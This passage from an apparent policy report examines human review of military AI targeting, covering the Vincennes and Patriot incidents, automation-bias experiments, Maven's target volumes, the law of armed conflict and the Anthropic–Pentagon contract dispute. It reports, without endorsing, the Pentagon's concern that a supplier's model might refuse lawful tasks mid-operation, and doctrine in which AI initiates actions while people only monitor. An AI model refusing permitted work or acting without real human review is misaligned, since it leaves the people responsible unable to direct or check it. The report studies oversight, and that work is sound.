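To meet these conditions in practice, someone reviewing ranked tracks needs time to examine the track, independent evidence, a visible reason for the rank, and authority to refuse the recommendation. The evidence needs to be independent because a reviewer who checks a label against the database it came from will simply confirm it, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school at Minab. The reason needs to be something the reviewer can check, such as "no reply to two queries, closest approach 6.9 km"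 rather than "Priority 2". The reviewer has little real authority to refuse if accepting a recommendation takes one click and refusing it takes a page of justification.

Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would be a poor way to choose which targets to check. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

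### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner since take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the system's tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a civil transponder code throughout. But the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

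The trouble began when the operator responsible for identification selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft share. His equipment accepted replies only from a set area, which did not move with the track and stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He received a military reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, wrongly associated it with the airliner, and announced an F-14. Aegis never attached that reply to the airliner's track, but the crew continued to identify the airliner as an F-14.

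When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the same figures on his console but passed the reports on without looking at them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently. The four matching accounts may therefore have amounted to a single source, like several copies of one false broadcast.

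The captain of *Vincennes* had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took most of his attention. The large display in front of him could not show altitude. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. About 18 miles away, the commander of the frigate *Sides* had independent evidence and had judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to *The Fog of War*, by the navy historian Cox (2018), he assumed that *Vincennes* had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment.

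A reused track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474. *Sides* tracked it as 4131, and Aegis adopted that number after matching the two tracks. The number 4474 was then reassigned to another aircraft. Cox writes that when the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet approaching its carrier.

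The official timeline partly supports this account. It records an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but the tapes show 383. The inquiry ruled out a track crossover because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis published by the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the switched numbers as one possible explanation for the altitude error. The inquiry offers others, including an operator confusing range with altitude.

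General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal in the captain's decision to fire, while Crowe thought it probably was not. The investigation found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's system.

This finding favours trust in machines, but it is easy to overstate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official file does not support this. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and the track's first label was "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew misread accurate measurements, or didn't look at them, but they had no machine identification to overrule.

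The case therefore shows that people under stress can miss correct data on their own screens, but it does not show how they would treat a label from a learned classifier. A classifier given the altitude and civil code might have labelled the aircraft an airliner, or an F-14 with a high score if it had also received the stray military reply.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that can classify and engage targets automatically. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, it was mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

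Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16 without firing, and about a week after that a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the F-16 responded to the lock-on by bombing a radar.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. In a statement to Parliament, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) said that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally, and also lists Patriot's classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training among the key factors. The battery was operating in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that it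 had no working link to other units, not that it had no crew. The operators had little independent evidence for checking the classification, and if it was right, the missile was probably heading for their own radar.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a report that is mostly classified. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the "operating protocol was largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the task force thought Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that identification systems had performed poorly and that Patriot's data could not be combined with data from other sensors.

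The army already knew that identification was weak. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an army briefing according to which exercises in the region had shown too few aircraft being positively identified. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. Training crews to trust a classification with known weaknesses was the organisation's mistake more than the operators'. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, placing the fault with the people who wrote the procedures if those procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

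The task force also called Patriot a "substantial success" because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. Manual operation might have saved the aircraft but let a missile through, and public accounts do not record how often crews correctly overruled the system. The low base rate of missiles made the problem worse. Patriot shot down about nine in the whole campaign, while friendly aircraft flew every day.

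None of these accounts attributes the errors to machine learning. The lesson about training crews to accept a classification applies to any classifier, but the losses do not show that a machine-learned classifier would make more mistakes. Manual control would not have supplied the missing friend-or-foe reply either.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a program's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the program gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a program's advice despite having evidence that the program is more reliable than the alternatives. A reviewer can show both, for example by ignoring alarms after many false ones while never questioning the tracks that raise no alarm.

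Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in a 2022 experiment, published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. The sample included few experts, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

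In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by looking at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the advice, whether it was right, and whether the adviser was described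 as extensively tested or still in testing.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice when given it, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
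| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The third row adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. It is the most useful measure of automation bias because the second row's total includes rounds with correct advice. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

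The reason for the difference is less clear. The public scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people gained experience of AI tools in that time. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it.

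The figures for algorithm aversion are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets completing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis contains 516. Since the advice was randomly right or wrong, only about half of the rounds with advice should have been contradictions. If the analysis included the rest, many "rejections" were cases in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed, and the real aversion rate could be far below 44%. This problem affects the figures for automation bias less, because they count only participants who changed their answers.

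The study is good evidence that some future officers resist wrong advice on a short visual task. It did not measure errors of omission, which matter most for threats near the bottom of a list. Nor did it test tired officers, whose attention may decline as they work through hundreds of cases during a shift.

### Time for each target

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it. She says he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

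This is a secondhand account of one targeter's experience. Frequent acceptance doesn't prove automation bias, because accepting nearly every suggestion would be reasonable if nearly every suggestion were right. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether his trust was justified. His limited view of the reasons behind the suggestions is more concerning, because it would have made a wrong suggestion hard to recognise.

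Manson also says that Maven had the capacity to process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Officials say US forces actually struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day.

An invented case shows what such a rise could do to human review. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes a day between them, without breaks:

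| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 9.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Share that could get a 30-minute check | 32% | 6.4% |
| Wrong targets, if 5% are wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Assumed share of wrong targets that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 150 |

Targets rise fivefold, but wrong approvals rise fifteenfold because reviewers also catch a smaller share of the errors. The catch rates are assumptions, and a unit would have to measure its own. The legal duty to verify a target is the same however many targets are waiting. Keeping 9.6 minutes per target would take 100 reviewers. This complicates the claim that 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000, because a smaller staff also has fewer hours for checking.

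Reviewers could divide their time unevenly. If they spent one minute on each of 4,000 routine targets, they would have 5.6 minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. This works only if the routine targets are easier to judge. An old database entry recorded with high confidence, such as the one reported in the Minab case, could look routine.

The Lavender system, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is a disputed example of rapid human review. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

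Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, responsibility shifts from hurried reviewers to the people who set the threshold, but the identifications are no more accurate. A low threshold lets through more wrongly identified people, and a reviewer who sees only the evidence behind the original score may approve them however long the review takes. It is unclear from public evidence how much time reviewers usually had.

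### When software is the better judge

Human review can also make a decision worse. Suppose a reviewer working alone labels 80% of tracks correctly, the software labels 90% correctly, their errors are independent, and there are two possible labels. They will disagree on 26% of all tracks, with the software right on 18% and the reviewer right on 8%.

A reviewer who always accepts the software's answer will be right 90% of the time. One who accepts its corrections half the time when they are right, and 8% of the time when they are wrong, will score

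80% + 0.5 × 18% − 0.08 × 8% = 88.4%

This reviewer is better than a person alone but slightly worse than the software. To outperform the software while still following 8% of its wrong advice, the reviewer would have to accept more than 59% of its correct advice. A perfect reviewer would reach 98%, so helping people judge disagreements well could improve results considerably.

The case for machine support is therefore strong where the software's accuracy has been measured and people are tired, rushed or inexperienced. A program that showed the *Vincennes* crew "climbing, civil code only" might have led them to question their mistaken belief that they were under attack. In the DASH experiments, the best software reportedly produced more viable plans than people did, although the conditions favoured the software. The case is weaker where nobody knows the software's error rate or where its errors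 are more harmful than a person's. A human reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably prevent attacks on airliners.

### Testing the remedies

**Better displays.** After the *Vincennes* inquiry, investigators recommended adding an altitude option to the large display and exploring a way to make the area for friend-or-foe replies follow the selected track. Crowe suggested adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" label. These proposals directly address errors the crew made, so there is good reason to expect them to help, even without an experiment. They would not help an operator who never looked at the display.

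In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Among the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's tables give higher overall rates of change than its text, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact values. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was randomly right or wrong under both descriptions, so the description could not help anyone choose correctly. The result shows that a statement about reliability can change behaviour. Such a statement would improve decisions only if it were accurate for current conditions, and an overconfident classifier would mislead the people who pay attention to its stated confidence.

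**Explanations.** Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a high-ranked track, a short list of the evidence, with its age and source and a link to the original image, would therefore probably help more than a paragraph on how the model works.

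Reviewers could record their own assessment before they see the software's, which would keep the software's answer from shaping their first impression. The West Point experiment used this order in every round with advice, so it can't show whether the order helped. People who have committed to an answer may also be more reluctant to change it when the software is right. Kahn and colleagues note that their data can't distinguish distrust of AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

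The method also takes time. In the invented case with 5,000 targets, judging one target in ten this way, at five minutes each, would use 2,500 of the 9,600 minutes and leave 1.6 minutes for each of the others. The unit would gain 500 independent judgements a day to compare with the software's.

**Planted errors.** Supervisors could plant errors in the daily queue, as proposed for whole-chain trials, and count how many the reviewers catch. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who expect occasional errors may therefore stay more alert, but this finding does not establish that planted errors would have the same effect in a targeting cell.

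Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch. Adding 100 wrong targets a day to a queue of 5,000 would add just over three hours to the reviewers' combined workload. If they caught 60, the unit would know that it catches about 60% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and a separate safeguard would have to remove them before the list reached anyone who could order a strike. During combat, it would be safer to run the test on a training copy of the queue.

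**Samples of low-ranked tracks.** The other remedies mostly help with tracks that already have a reviewer's attention. The random inspections suggested earlier for correcting training data could also reveal hostile tracks that the system has ranked too low, although the studies cited here do not test this. If five of 1,000 low-ranked tracks are hostile and staff inspect 50 at random, they have a 23% chance of finding at least one. Over ten similar days, the chance rises to 92%. Random checks would reveal a persistent fault in the ranking within a week or two, but on any given day they would probably miss all five hostile tracks.

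## Legal duties and institutional oversight

When a reviewer approves a wrong target, the people who planned or decided on the attack are judged under the law of armed conflict, whatever software ranked the target. That law contains no standard for testing the software or for recording how staff used it. Governments have to set those standards, and US policy is much more detailed for autonomous weapons than for decision-support software.

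### The duties of those who plan an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the main rules on attacks. A ranked list helps with only part of each duty:

| Duty | What it requires | What a ranking leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Whether the label behind the rank is right and current |
| Proportionality | No attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | The civilian harm, which threat scores seldom include |
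| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target proves not to be military | Whether anyone has checked |

An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a school or house is being used for military purposes, the protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not. They therefore need evidence of the building's current use, which a database label from years ago does not provide.

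The treaty sets no probability above which an attack becomes lawful. The unknown aircraft in the earlier examples had a 69% probability of being hostile, which leaves a nearly one-in-three chance that it was harmless. Whether a captain may fire on it depends on what else the crew can learn in time and on what could happen if they wait.

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the protocol, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, still binds all three. Its rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, according to the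 ICRC's online casebook. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which contains the duty of precaution. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the duty to verify targets therefore came from customary law.

### "Feasible" when time is short

Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared on joining the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the military and other circumstances at the time. Queguiner argues that the rules on precautions are clear standards of conduct even though their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes. Hitting the wrong target is therefore not automatically a breach. An investigator has to ask what the planners could have done with the time and information they had.

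In the earlier example, an aircraft heading towards a ship reaches its closest point in 158 seconds. The crew can call it by radio and check its altitude and transponder code, but they can't wait for a satellite image. Staff usually have more time to check a building, because most buildings will still be there the next day. Commanders who choose to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war create much of the time pressure themselves. Surprise is a valid military reason for speed, but a poor reason for skipping a check that staff could have made before the war began.

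Software can hinder verification by sending reviewers so many targets that each gets less than two minutes. It can also help by making some checks feasible that used to take hours, such as comparing a site's label with the latest image. An armed force that can make this comparison in seconds has little excuse for not making it. The required care also grows with the risk to civilians, according to *Principle of precautions* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. A target beside houses should therefore get a longer check than a radar on an empty hill, even if the software ranks the radar higher.

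In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker described precaution as a continuous duty of those with the authority and practical capability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a given level of command upwards, but the speaker saw no basis for this in the treaty. An operator who sees only a label and a priority rank has little practical capability to verify a target. By this reasoning, much of the responsibility falls on the commander who set the pace and on the officials who approved a display that hides the evidence.

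### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023) covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the January 2023 version is its first major update.

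Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Developers must also show that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the exclusions, which include mines, unarmed drones and systems for cyberspace operations.

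Decision support is not on that list, and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing operators to targets and prioritizing them. The general requirements could therefore apply to a ship's combat system that ranks tracks for its own missiles. But the Maven Smart System feeds many weapons and is not a weapon system, so it largely falls outside the directive. If two programs ranked the same tracks with the same model, the directive's testing rules might apply only to the one built into a weapon.

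On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. By law it must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may learn of a revision before the public does. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could also settle whether the directive covers software like Maven.

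The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing the change publicly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor them. At present, people initiate the actions. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But the change would weaken human review, because an action could go ahead unless someone intervened, and a busy monitor might miss it.

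### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy* created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that removing barriers is overdue but insufficient, because the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations, and that a June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but does not assign it to an office or fund it.

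Thirty days would be enough for the quick automated tests suggested earlier, but probably not for the slower trials with real crews. The board can waive a Pentagon testing rule but not the law of armed conflict, so a commander might have to rely on untested software while remaining responsible for verifying its targets.

An audit published on 14 October gives some evidence of how developers work. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office asked about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon issued in a 2021 memo, which is not binding in the way a department instruction would be.

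| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after fielding | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that helps teach the principles, as of February | 3 of 10 |

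Most teams had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers do not prove neglect. Ten projects are too few to estimate rates for the other 290 or so. The staffing figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a survey. The auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

### The September hearing and legislation

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can publicise problems but does not write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), names decision support systems and raises the question of whether existing legal mechanisms are enough. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses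 argued that human approval may not ensure human control. The five listed witnesses represented two human rights groups, two policy institutes and a university. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the hearing is a better record of the critics' case than of how targeting staff work.

The laws Congress has already passed deal mainly with weapons. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 and, until the end of 2029, send it a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress would not learn from these reports how many wrong targets staff approved after Maven recommended them.

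Newer proposals come closer. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents, and the House bill on the Minab strike would require the Pentagon to hand over its final report. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed Senate moves to restrict military AI but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

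Individual members of Congress have also asked for investigations. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and the director of national intelligence about Minab and the cancelled boarding of a Chinese ship. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence. The senators' letter relies on press reports that AI was at fault in the two cases, and inspectors could check whether it was.

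### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a supplier can limit what armed forces do with its model. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Two months later the Pentagon insisted on access to Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

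On 4 March 2026 Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply chain risk, using two separate laws. The label bars contractors from using Claude in work for the Pentagon, but under the later court ruling it does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Federal district court in California | Struck down one designation and found a violation of Anthropic's right to free speech |
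| 25 September 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| 18 November 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The government asked the full court to refuse |

The Pentagon's main argument is that limits built in by a supplier make a model less reliable, because the model may refuse a task that the department considers lawful and necessary, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The appeals court's majority accepted this. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the law depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

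Anthropic argues that the law was aimed at hostile foreign actors, and that the ruling extends it to any contractor that refuses a demand. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for notice and a chance to respond, and that he retaliated against the company for its statements on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of supply chain risk the law covers.

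On 20 November the request for a rehearing was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's response that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

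A win for Anthropic would change little in battle management, because its two restrictions do not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

Suppliers' leverage is also shrinking. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the June memorandum requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This rule is reasonable, because a company should not be able to switch off a ship's software during an attack. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but another may accept the terms, so company policies are a weak substitute for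 public rules on targeting.

### The Red Cross, the United Nations and the REAIM summits

International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In Geneva, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of negotiations on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for a binding treaty. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, reports that more than 100 states wanted new law, but Russia's objections blocked it under the convention's consensus rule. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, with a target date of 2028. The newsletter adds that the UN describes these weapons as working without intervention by a human operator, so Maven would fall outside such a treaty.

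The Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the rest. It has not sought a ban on decision-support software, but argues that it should assist human judgement without replacing it, and that users need enough time and information to question the output. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, including systems other than weapons, at every stage of a system's life.

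The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover all military uses of AI, but their declarations are voluntary. The United States endorsed the texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

### Whether decision support needs its own rules

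Opponents of new rules start from Article 57, which binds whoever plans or decides on an attack, whatever technology they use. A rule written for one technology may soon be out of date, and "decision support" could cover anything from a target ranker to a spreadsheet. Extra approvals could also delay a defence against missiles. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis that software might one day do as well as a person. Even if they are right, a commander would need evidence that the software matches human performance, and the US military has published no error rates for Maven.

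Supporters of specific rules argue that individual criminal liability leaves gaps. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But software is not a subordinate, and an operator's honest mistake is not normally a war crime. If a developer sets a threshold too low, an official approves the system, an operator trusts it and a commander signs the target list, civilians may die without any individual having committed a crime. The state may still be responsible for a breach, but that does little to show which of the four people should have acted differently.

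The second argument is stronger, though it doesn't require new principles of law. The United States already treats the law of armed conflict as insufficient for autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 also requires testing and approval. The usual reason for treating decision support more lightly is that a human approves each target. But the *Vincennes* and Patriot incidents show that this person may not provide an independent check, and automation bias can weaken the check further. A sensible rule would require testing and monitoring for any software whose output can lead to the use of force, and would exempt office tools. Urgent self-defence would not need a new approval for each shot, because the testing would already be complete.

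### Records for reconstructing a decision

Much of this disagreement comes down to evidence that outsiders cannot see. Records can't prevent a mistaken attack that is already under way, but they let investigators find its cause and can protect a commander who acted reasonably. An investigator would need the records already suggested for monitoring error rates, and several more:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
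|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and date | Did the decision rest on an old image, or on one report counted three times? |
| Model version, thresholds and loss table in force | Did new evidence change the label, or a new setting? |
| Full output, with alternatives and stated confidence | How much doubt had the system calculated? |
| The screen as the operator saw it | Could the operator have noticed the conflict? |
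| Each person's actions, with times | Who checked the target, and for how long? |
| Verification steps, estimate of civilian harm and legal advice | Was the attack lawful on the information available then? |
| Result and later corrections | Which other targets have the same fault? |

The time of each entry is essential because the law judges a decision on the information available when it was made. If staff correct a database entry after a strike by overwriting it, nobody can later establish what the planners saw. The system aboard *Vincennes* had recorded that the airliner was climbing, so the inquiry could show it.

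Systems that use language models must keep fuller records than older software. The same request can produce a different answer the next time, so the system must save each answer. Investigators may also want to test the model, which could soon be out of service because new ones arrive every month. Contracts should therefore give the Pentagon the right to keep a working copy.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each record took 20 megabytes, 5,000 targets a day would fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Full video would need much more space, but the system could save the frames that staff used and a link to the rest. The times in the log need careful reading, because staff may leave a target open on a screen for ten minutes but look at it for only ten seconds.

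Parts of such a rule already exist. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them in decisions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI must also record the models, versions and significant data sets involved. That instruction covers writing and testing software. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an equivalent for target recommendations, although recording the same three items would be a reasonable start.

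Neither a unit under investigation nor the company whose software may be at fault should hold the only copy of the records. Cleared inspectors could use a second copy, protected against changes, to check an official account without revealing a system's weaknesses to an opponent.
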